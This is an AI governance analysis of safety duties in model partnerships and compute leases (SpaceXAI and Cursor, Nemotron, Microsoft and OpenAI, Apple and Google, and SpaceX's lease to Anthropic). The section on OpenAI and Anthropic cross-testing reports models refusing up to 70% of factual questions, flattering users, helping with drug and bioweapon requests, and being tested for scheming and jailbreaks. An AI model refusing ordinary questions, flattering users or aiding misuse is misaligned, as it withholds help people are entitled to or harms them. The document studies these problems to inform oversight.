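SpaceXAI presents the models' ability to do AI research as a selling point. It asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to make its own chat service faster. In five hours the model tried 297 possible improvements and proposed seven code changes, three of which SpaceXAI now uses. If OpenAI or Anthropic had been the partner, it would probably have wanted these results for its own risk assessment, since both companies' frameworks cover this ability.

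This arrangement is closest to the rule in the previous section that lets the company releasing the model decide. SpaceXAI's name was on the model, its framework covered the model, and it published the tests. This was easy because Cursor had no published framework that could conflict with xAI's. A partnership between two companies with frameworks would be harder, and Grok 4.5 offers little guidance on it.

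### What changed when SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceXAI released the Grok 4.6 card on 12 August, two days before the purchase closed. SpaceXAI had described Grok 4.5 as part of a family of models "from SpaceXAI and Cursor", but it described Grok 4.6 as part of its own family, "developed in collaboration with Cursor".

The testing improved somewhat. SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators, whom it did not name, a version of Grok 4.6 without restrictions, and reported that they had confirmed its own findings on hacking ability. Standard attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards succeeded 0.04% of the time, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but the success rate on another set of such attempts rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. SpaceXAI corrected several results five days later, including those on hacking, self-harm and honesty.

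After the purchase, SpaceX owned both partners and could settle any disagreement between them about safety. But the framework's wording did not automatically change. It is a policy of xAI, the legal entity behind the SpaceXAI name, and covers xAI's models. Unless SpaceX extends the framework to Cursor, it might still not cover a Composer model.

SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes the model as another joint project, built on a larger base model, and again refers readers to SpaceXAI's model card for the safeguard tests.

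The purchase also led to a dispute with OpenAI, which had supplied models to Cursor for nearly four years. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel if Cursor changed ownership. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would cancel because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use. It cited earlier contract violations by Musk's companies and proposed to cut off access on 12 November.

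OpenAI extended that deadline and then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor's editor Grok Build. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the editor and adds limits on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. OpenAI described these limits only in general terms, but they presumably restrict using those outputs to train competing models.

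OpenAI was supplying a finished model, so it could end Cursor's access by switching off the service. If a competitor bought a co-developer's partner, the co-developer could cancel the contract, but that would not by itself remove the shared checkpoints from the partner's computers.

### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March 2026. Its first project is a base model that Nvidia and Mistral develop together on Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia (2026) says it plans to release the model openly and build its Nemotron 4 family on it.

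The other members are Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Together they are to supply data, evaluations and expertise for post-training. For example, Black Forest Labs brings experience with images and video, and Sarvam works on voice and Indian languages. LangChain promised to build software for running the model as an agent, test its capabilities rigorously and let developers observe what it does.

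Some of this work could help with safety, especially LangChain's tools for observing agents. But the evaluations in the announcement mostly concern the model's performance. Cursor, for instance, promised test data to improve "the quality and reliability of the base models for developers". Nvidia did not say who would test for dangerous capabilities or which safety framework would apply. The only mention of safety came from Reflection AI's chief executive, who wanted to build "open and safe models".

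The two lead developers' earlier promises do not fill this gap well. In December 2025, neither had a published framework that set conditions for withholding a model. Such conditions matter most for open models because their release cannot be undone.

Nvidia, its partners and anyone who downloads the base model can train it further, so whoever tests it would need to consider what that training could plausibly add, as well as what the model can do at release.

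Cursor joined this coalition about a month before it announced its partnership with SpaceX. It was then supplying test data to the coalition and training data to SpaceX, for competing projects. After what happened with CursorBench, the coalition would have good reason to ask whether any of Cursor's tests had also ended up in Grok's training data. If Cursor stayed in the coalition after August, one of the coalition's members now belongs to a company that builds its own frontier models.

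### Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board

Microsoft supplied the computing power and OpenAI trained the models, whereas SpaceXAI and Cursor divided the training between them. Microsoft and OpenAI both sold products based on the models. They also created a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. The other partnerships seem to lack such a board.

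In 2022, Microsoft bypassed the board when it ran trials in India of a version of Bing that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the trials had used an OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

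The trials show the limits of a joint board when one partner already has the model and a product to put it in. Microsoft could start a trial without any action by OpenAI, so the board depended on Microsoft to tell it about it. The trials were small, though, and they do not show how the board worked in later years.

The public also had to wait for test results. Microsoft opened its new Bing to users in February 2023. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-4 and published the results of its safety tests, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on the model. Neither company had published a frontier safety framework by then, so the board was the main safeguard covering both.

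Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, a panel of independent experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has built AGI. The panel's decision affects commercial rights, because Microsoft keeps its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. Verifying that a system is AGI does not establish that it is safe to use.

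Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say in their announcement what those guardrails would be or who would judge them.

The October terms, which later amendments may have changed, also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with third parties, and OpenAI to develop some products with third parties. Limits on computing power apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI. Microsoft could therefore use OpenAI's methods in a model it builds with another company. OpenAI would have no part in that project, and its framework would probably not cover the model.

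### Apple's models based on Gemini

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple will base its next generation of models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. The models will power Apple's AI features, including a more personalised version of its assistant Siri. Apple said these features would continue to run on its devices and private cloud servers.

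In their joint statement, Apple and Google promised to maintain Apple's privacy standards but did not say who is responsible for testing the models for dangerous capabilities. Google publishes safety tests of its Gemini models, but how well the results apply to Apple's versions depends on how Apple changes the models. If Apple mainly shrinks them to fit on a phone, Google's results may well overstate what Apple's versions can do. If Apple trains them further on new data or connects them to new tools, the results might not cover abilities that Apple has added.

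Apple had no published safety framework in December 2025. Google DeepMind's framework does not specify whose models it covers, so a generous reading might include a model that Apple has adapted. But the framework does not bind Apple, which would still make the changes to the model and decide when to release it.

### The four partnerships compared

Of the partners covered here, only Microsoft and OpenAI are publicly known to have set up a joint safety check, and one of them skipped it. The entries for Nvidia and Apple describe what the companies announced in March and January 2026, respectively.

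| Partnership | Compute | Data and staff | Name | Published safety tests | Framework cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI and Cursor (Grok 4.5) | SpaceXAI | Both companies | Grok | SpaceXAI, six days after release | None by name; xAI's for Grok 4.6 |
| Nemotron Coalition (first base model) | Nvidia | Nvidia and Mistral, with help from the other members | Nemotron 4, for the models Nvidia builds on it | Announcement assigned no dangerous-capability tests | None in the announcement |
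| Microsoft and OpenAI (GPT-4) | Microsoft | OpenAI | GPT-4 at OpenAI, Bing at Microsoft | OpenAI, five weeks after Bing's public launch | None yet published by either; joint safety board instead |
| Apple and Google (Apple's Gemini-based models) | Google's cloud technology; Apple's devices and servers for running the models | Google supplies the base model, Apple builds on it | Apple | Google for Gemini; joint statement assigned no tests of Apple's versions | None in the joint statement |

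## Who runs the dangerous-capability evaluations?

A joint model is harder to test for dangerous capabilities than one company's own model, because different partners hold what the tests require. SpaceXAI published the safety tests of Grok 4.5, but neither Nvidia nor Apple assigned this work to anyone in its announcement. If the partners don't assign it, the company that releases the model will probably test it with whatever access it has.

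### What an evaluator needs

The evaluator needs checkpoints saved during training, because a model can cross a capability threshold long before anyone plans to release it. The partner that runs the training saves these checkpoints and decides when to hand them over. If that partner takes a month to hand one over, the results describe a model that has since had another month of training.

The tester also needs a version of the model without refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the tester can't tell whether it could. The partner in charge of post-training can usually supply this version, though it may have to make one specially. The partner that runs the online service may also have to switch off its filters.

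The evaluator should be allowed to fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples) if others will be able to do so. Those others include each partner, anyone who steals the weights and, if the partners publish them, everyone. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even these did not reach its High threshold. In a joint project, fine-tuning requires the consent of everyone who has rights over the weights. Some may hesitate because the fine-tuned copy could be more dangerous than the model they intend to sell.

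Testing also takes computing power, especially when the model works for hours on each task and the tester repeats the task many times. The owner of the hardware decides how much testing gets, and may have to take chips away from training to provide it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists shared computing power for safety work among the ways labs could cooperate. Sharing it would allow faster and more intensive tests, and would keep labs from giving safety a lower priority when resources are short.

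An evaluator who knows what is in the training data can better tell whether answers leaked into it, as Cursor's codebase did. The evaluator can also see which capabilities to test more closely, such as biology if the model was trained on many virology papers. The partners that contributed the data know most about it but may regard it as a trade secret. Instead of sharing it, they could let the evaluator check whether particular test questions appear in it, which would reveal much less.

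The evaluator needs experts who can write questions about weapons and judge the answers. Some of this material is hazardous and some is classified, so the experts may need security clearance. Governments are more likely than AI companies to employ such people.

One partner will seldom have everything needed for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose one company owns the chips and trains the base model, while the other supplies data and does the post-training. The first company has the checkpoints and the computing power. The second has the version without refusals and knows what is in its data. Perhaps neither has experts with security clearances. Unless their contract gives the evaluator access to both companies' resources, either company could test in good faith and still miss a dangerous ability.

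### How much depends on the tester

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers write better instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, let it reason for longer, allow it more attempts or fine-tune it. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester did too little to bring it out. A high score is usually more informative, if the answers did not leak and the grading was sound.

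The number of attempts a tester allows can by itself make a large difference to the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. A test with one attempt will usually record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with fifty it is above 99%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figures would probably be lower. But an attacker who can tell when an attack has worked can keep trying, so a single-attempt test would badly understate the risk.

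OpenAI (2025) found that results depended on the test settings when it examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one set of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), the Claude models resisted better with their reasoning switched off. In another, they matched OpenAI's o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so counting every refusal as ignorance would have revealed little about what they knew.

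These tests measured behaviour more than dangerous abilities, so they do not show how much the same problems would change a biology or hacking score. The problems can still affect those scores, and a partner that wants an early release has little reason to look for them.

According to the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven of the twelve published frameworks stated that the company intended to elicit a model's full abilities. xAI's and Nvidia's did not, although either company may have added such a statement since. Under its framework at the time, Anthropic was to assess what attackers could do with full access to the model, funding and up to a year to work. A company usually tests a model for much less than a year, so it has to estimate how much further an attacker with a year would get.

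### Four ways to divide the testing

The partners can leave testing to the lead partner, test separately, form a joint team or hire an outside evaluator. EU law makes some companies responsible for testing regardless of what the partners agree, but the partners can still decide by contract who does the work.

| Who tests | Cost | Conflict of interest | If results disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead partner | Lowest, with one team and one set of tests | High, because the tester usually wants to release the model | There is no rival result, so the other partner can only question the method |
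| Each partner separately | Up to twice as much | Each partner may want a release, but neither controls the other's tests | The partners need a rule for which result to act on |
| A joint team | One set of tests, plus the time needed to agree on methods and share access | Both employers may want a release | The team can investigate, but someone must have the final say |
| An outside evaluator or government institute | Fees or public money, extra time and secure access to the model | Usually lower, but a paid evaluator may want repeat business and a government may have political aims | The evaluator can report its result but usually cannot stop a release |

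SpaceXAI and Cursor appear to have left the safety tests mainly to the lead partner. This makes sense if that partner knows the model best and has the only experienced evaluators. But the other partner has to trust a report it cannot check. Giving it the right to read the full test records and rerun a sample of the tests would solve much of this problem with little extra work.

Separate testing provides a better check, but the partners may get different scores from the same weights. They should usually act on the higher score, since weak elicitation can easily produce a low one. Before dismissing the higher score, they should look for leaked answers or grading errors. Unlike averaging the scores, this approach prevents a partner that tests carelessly from cancelling out a worrying result from one that tests well.

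A joint team can combine one partner's checkpoints with the other's data and expertise. Felstead argues that joint testing avoids blind spots unique to individual labs and makes results more consistent. But if the team makes a mistake in its method, there may be no second result to reveal it. The team also needs direct access to the checkpoints. Otherwise it has to rely on the partners to submit models, as Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board did.

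An outside evaluator has less reason to want the model released, but it knows the model less well and so may elicit fewer of its capabilities. An evaluator that can reach the model only through an ordinary online service cannot inspect checkpoints or change the weights. The auditors promised under the White House accord could help, but the labs will choose them, and the commitments Stan reports do not appear to require the auditors to test a joint model.

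For most partnerships, it seems best to have a joint team run the evaluations during training and an outside evaluator run them before release. The joint team can test each checkpoint quickly, and the outside evaluator can repeat the most important tests. Both partners could agree in advance to accept the outside evaluator's result, much as hospitals in some medical trials rely on a single ethics review. That would avoid an argument over results just before launch.

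### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, which competitors rarely do. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models so they would not interfere with the tests.

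OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They also resisted attempts to extract a secret from those instructions about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models. They resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall. The Claude models refused more factual questions than o3 and o4-mini but gave fewer false answers.

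Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. They also helped with requests involving biological weapons and terrorist scenarios, according to a summary in Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The Claude models were more cautious, but they regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

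The exchange was useful partly because the companies had thought of different tests. Anthropic's included tests for whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI saw value in trying its models in areas it had not prioritised. OpenAI also found the tests fairly easy to run, though it thought standard testing software would make future exchanges easier. Partners with a joint model could get some of the same benefits by running each other's tests.

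The exercise is a weaker guide to testing the dangerous capabilities of a shared, unreleased model. OpenAI wanted to learn what models tend to try in difficult situations, and did not estimate how likely real-world harm was. It tested Claude through a public online service, so it did not have the weights or training checkpoints. Some of its prompts came from people who had looked for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and those prompts could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI warned against sweeping comparisons for reasons like these.

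Each company was also testing a competitor's product, which gave it some reason to find faults. Two companies that share a model may instead both benefit from a clean result, so mutual testing gives less protection than it does between rivals.

Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests. Still, a commercial dispute could interrupt safety testing in a partnership. A good contract would preserve the evaluator's access during unrelated disputes.

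### What governments can test

The US government's main AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

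The agreements with developers let the center test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. The center can therefore provide some of the cleared experts that companies lack. The announcement does not mention access to training data or permission to fine-tune.

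These agreements are with companies, and NIST's announcement does not list any models. A joint model would presumably come under an agreement if one of the five companies offered it for testing. The center announced its agreement with xAI two months before Grok 4.5 came out, but SpaceXAI named no outside evaluator for the model's dangerous-capability tests. Nvidia, Mistral and Apple are not among the five. If Apple changed a Gemini model substantially, Google's agreement might cover the original but not Apple's version.

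The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, focuses on models instead. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a threshold based on classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can ask about a model that is still in development, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

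Like the limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed, this threshold would apply to a joint model whoever owned it. But the order does not define "developer", so it is unclear which partner should come forward. It also has no rule for a version that one partner has trained further, and its threshold does not cover biology or chemistry. The more detailed testing framework may answer some of these questions. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

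The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the agency's director both set the standard and judge models against it. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI developers for money. This would take more time and resources, but those centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. They could also suit a joint model, since neither partner would be paying them.

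The US center may lack the capacity and independence to be the main check on joint models. It receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report there informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that this could make the center's findings political, while others think it could bring more influence and money. Partners who want the public to see the evaluation results would need to publish them themselves.

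The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the US center's budget, and it also relies on voluntary cooperation. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These are with individual companies and are not legally binding, so they do not entitle the institute to test a joint model. Access for later models may have been broader, but a partnership that wants the institute's help should name the institute in its request and specify which model versions the institute may test.

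### Who retests when the copies diverge?

Suppose two companies, A and B, finish a joint model, test it and each take a copy. Company A sells its copy almost unchanged. Company B spends four months training its copy to plan laboratory experiments. The original test results still describe A's model fairly well, but they may badly understate what B's can do in biology.

B should normally be responsible for the new test, because it has the weights and knows what it changed, but it does not have to run the test itself. If A has better biology evaluators, the contract could require B to give them access and pay for their time. If A refuses to share its tests with a competitor, an outside evaluator could run them for both.

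Some changes need only a partial evaluation. If B changes only its filters, it can retest just the safeguards. After a small amount of training, it could run a short set of tests, then a full evaluation if the scores rise noticeably. If B gives the model new tools, it should test the model with those tools, even if the weights have not changed. Publishing the weights would call for a full evaluation that includes fine-tuning.

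The partners also need to agree on when small changes together require a new full test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, called for a comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, among other triggers. Suppose that since the shared model's last full test, A had fine-tuned it for three months and then B for four. If each company counted only its own work, neither would reach six months, although the model had seven months of improvements. The partners should therefore count both companies' work together.

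If B finds in its evaluations that four months of extra training gave its copy a dangerous ability, similar training could probably give the same ability to A's copy or a stolen one. B should therefore have to tell A promptly, even if it keeps its training methods secret. A could then decide whether to protect its copy more carefully or stop giving it to others.

If B later sends improved weights or training data back, A has to test the model it makes from them. The duties to retest and to warn each other should also outlast the partnership, because both companies may keep their copies and continue to train them.

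## Does renting out compute carry safety duties?

A company that rents out computing power generally has no duty to check whether its customer's models are dangerous. It promises to supply working machines, and usually some physical security, but seldom has any right to test the models. SpaceX's lease to Anthropic is unusual because the two companies compete and because Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has claimed a right to take the hardware back on safety grounds.

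### The lease between SpaceX and Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI had built to train Grok. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, and Anthropic immediately used the extra capacity to raise customers' usage limits, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

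Anthropic's lease soon extended to Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training a competing model, Grok 5. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended stock-market filing from 3 June, describes agreements for about 325,000 chips across both sites.

The original price was $1.25 billion a month, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. Either company could leave long before the agreements end in May 2029, but accounts of how soon have differed. SpaceX's first public filing mentioned only the 90 days' notice. Musk wrote on X on 28 May that SpaceX had agreed to lease the chips for only 180 days, with 90 days' notice on either side. Reuters pointed out that the filing had not mentioned a six-month lease.

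The 3 June filing may explain the difference, because it added an initial three-month period before either company could give notice. Those three months plus the 90 days' notice come to about 180 days. But Reuters understood Musk to mean that either company could give notice only after the 180 days, which would make the minimum about 270 days.

The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing of 26 October, described agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, with terms extending into 2029. A September draft had put the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (凤凰网, 2026).

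| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | Monthly price | How either company can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, first public filing | $1.25 billion | 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk, on X | Not part of the statement | 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice |
| 3 June | SpaceX, amended filing | $1.25 billion | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic, stock-market filing | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other |

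Both companies have reasons to avoid a long commitment. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back, though he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". Anthropic disclosed in November that it had used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, which cost much more than comparable long-term capacity, and that it plans to replace it as its long-term capacity arrives. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, assumes that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX lease first.

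### Is the right to "reclaim the compute" a safety commitment?

Just after the companies announced the lease, Musk wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they tried to make Claude good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. He added that SpaceX would rent to AI companies "taking the right steps", but that it kept a right to "reclaim the compute" from any customer whose AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026) reproduces the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*.

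It is unclear whether the contract includes this right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that it was not in the press release. SpaceX did not file the agreements themselves with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. When SEC staff asked about this, SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend. It said it could easily give the capacity to other customers and that either party could leave on 90 days' notice.

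SpaceX's public summary of the agreements mentions taking capacity back for its own projects "if needed in the future", but does not mention harm. Neither do the terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's October filing. The full contracts could still contain a clause about harm.

Even if they do, Musk's wording describes a power to terminate more than a safety commitment, because SpaceX did not promise to use that power. Musk gave no threshold, test or procedure, and did not say whether Anthropic could challenge a decision. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision".

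The wording also refers to harmful actions by the AI. Safety frameworks are meant to find a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, and a company renting out compute would miss the chance to do that if it waited for harm.

Once SpaceX can end the lease for any reason with 90 days' notice, a harm clause would add little to its rights. The clause would matter more before January 2027, or if it let SpaceX switch off the machines at once, because 90 days is a long time to leave a dangerous model running. Even an immediate shutdown would affect only SpaceX's machines, and Anthropic also uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft and could run the same model there.

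SpaceX's motives would be hard to judge from outside, because it might gain from disrupting a competitor but would also lose a great deal of money. Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, that SpaceX made more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google. That income could discourage SpaceX from acting on a real danger.

A landlord could turn this power into a useful commitment by agreeing on a capability threshold with the tenant and letting an independent evaluator decide whether a model had crossed it. If it had, the landlord would have to suspend that model but could not use the finding to take back all the chips. Nothing that SpaceX or Anthropic has disclosed suggests that their contract works this way.

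### Google as both tenant and landlord

Google signed a similar lease with SpaceX on 5 June. It agreed to pay $920 million a month and could leave if SpaceX did not deliver the chips within a month of the 30 September deadline, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) reported that the lease covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029. After 31 December 2026, either company can end it on 90 days' notice.

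The exit terms SpaceX disclosed deal with late delivery and notice, and none mentions dangerous models. Musk's statement in May referred to AI companies in general, so he may think it covers Google too. But he made it a month before Google signed, and it would not bind Google unless the contract included it.

Google also supplies computing power to Anthropic. If the law required every compute provider to inspect its customers' models, Google would have to inspect Claude, and SpaceX would have to inspect Claude and any Gemini model on its machines. All three companies would have good reason to object, since inspections could expose their research to competitors.

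### Does the landlord's framework apply?

xAI's and Amazon's frameworks are limited to their own models, so neither reaches a tenant's model on the company's hardware. Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's clauses name no owner, but neither company appears to treat its framework as a promise to test every customer's model. Anthropic's own framework still applies to Claude, whoever owns the chips.

A company that rents out compute can also set rules through its terms of use. Amazon Web Services' acceptable use policy, for example, bans illegal activity, the encouragement of violence or terrorism, and attacks on other computer systems. Amazon can investigate suspected violations and cut off access.

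Terms like these could let a compute provider act against a customer that used a model for hacking. But they do not require the customer to test whether a new model can hack, or to stop training if it can. A developer could train a model that was very good at designing pathogens without breaking these terms, as long as the training was lawful and nobody misused the model. SpaceX may have imposed stricter terms on Anthropic, but the public cannot check.

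### What can a landlord see?

A compute provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the renter has and how long they run. It can measure the chips' electricity use and usually the traffic between them. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks and move data between them in a regular pattern. When a model is answering users, the load rises and falls with demand. The provider can therefore often guess whether the renter is training a model or running one for users, though some post-training mixes the two kinds of work.

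The number of chips also gives a rough upper limit on the size of a training run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. If all 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 were H100s, together they could perform up to about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Training seldom reaches this peak, but at 40% of it, the site would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days. US lawmakers and officials have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for the largest models.

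This calculation shows only what a tenant could do with the chips. Anthropic could spend those 13 days answering customers' questions, running many small experiments or training one large model. It could also split a training project between landlords so that no landlord saw the whole project.

Electricity and traffic data reveal even less about how dangerous a model is. They do not show whether its training data included virology papers or whether it can find flaws in software. To learn that, SpaceX would need access to the model or to Anthropic's test results. A tenant has good reason to refuse a competitor such access, so the landlord is badly placed to run dangerous-capability evaluations.

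### Who protects the weights on a rival's machines?

Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the SpaceX agreements. That would help Anthropic in court if someone copied them, but it does not physically prevent copying. The compute provider controls the building and usually hires the people who repair the machines. It may also manage the network and the low-level software that starts each machine. The customer normally controls its own accounts, encryption keys and software. A security weakness on either side could expose the model weights.

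The tenant can limit what the landlord's staff can read. It can encrypt stored weights and keep the keys elsewhere. It can also restrict how much data leaves the site, which makes a large model's weights harder to copy out because the file is so big. Some chips support confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, recommends confidential computing, fewer copies of the weights, and stronger defences against insiders. These measures take engineering work and do not protect against every attack by someone with physical access.

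Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from 2025, required the company to document how its models would meet the security standard in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Version 3.4 does not appear to repeat that requirement, although the review of major contracts would be a natural place to check a compute provider's security. Most other frameworks include promises to protect model weights but do not specify who is responsible for what in a rented data centre.

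In November 2025, before the SpaceX lease, Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that a lab's weights can be no more secure than the data centres that host them. He concluded that Anthropic was probably failing to meet its commitment to resist corporate spies, because it could not keep out determined teams at its own cloud suppliers. His conclusion depends on how well Anthropic's technical controls work against those suppliers, which outsiders cannot test. If he is right, renting from a direct competitor makes the problem more serious.

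Another risk is that copies of the weights may remain after a lease ends, on storage drives, in backups or on faulty machines awaiting repair. The tenant needs time to delete them and evidence that it has succeeded. A sudden shutdown could make this harder if it cut off the tenant's access to its files. A landlord that reserves the right to reclaim its chips immediately should therefore let the tenant erase the copies under supervision.

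### Attempts to give landlords duties

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone, including computing suppliers, who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. The reports had to give the cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second at a single site with fast connections between the machines. Based on the H100 estimate, Colossus 1 would exceed it.

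Developers had to report much more, including their plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Under a lease like SpaceX's, Anthropic would therefore have had to do most of the safety reporting the order required. SpaceX would have had to report the cluster, and Anthropic might have had to as well if renting all of it counted as possession. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

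The Commerce Department proposed two rules while the order was in force. The first, in January 2024, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would not have applied to Anthropic as a customer, because Anthropic is American.

The second rule, proposed in September 2024, would have required quarterly reports on the largest training runs and clusters, whoever the customers were. The department expected it to affect no more than 15 companies. Like the executive order, it would have required owners to disclose their clusters without making them responsible for the safety of the models. Neither rule appears to have taken effect.

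California's legislature went further in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill would have placed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster whenever a customer used enough of it to train a model the bill covered. The operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it planned to train such a model. It would also have had to keep access records and be able to promptly shut down all the computing resources the customer was using to train or run models.

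California's SB 1047 required cluster operators to have a shutdown capability but set no rule for when to use it. The bill put other safety duties on developers, and an operator's shutdown could have helped meet those duties in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He thought its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. California's later law, SB 53, places its safety duties on developers and has no similar rules for cluster operators.

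Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues make the broadest case for safety duties in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They want compute providers to protect AI systems and infrastructure, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing, and act against customers that break the rules. Providers are useful for this because advanced AI needs large, expensive facilities, which relatively few companies own and which governments can find more easily than copied files.

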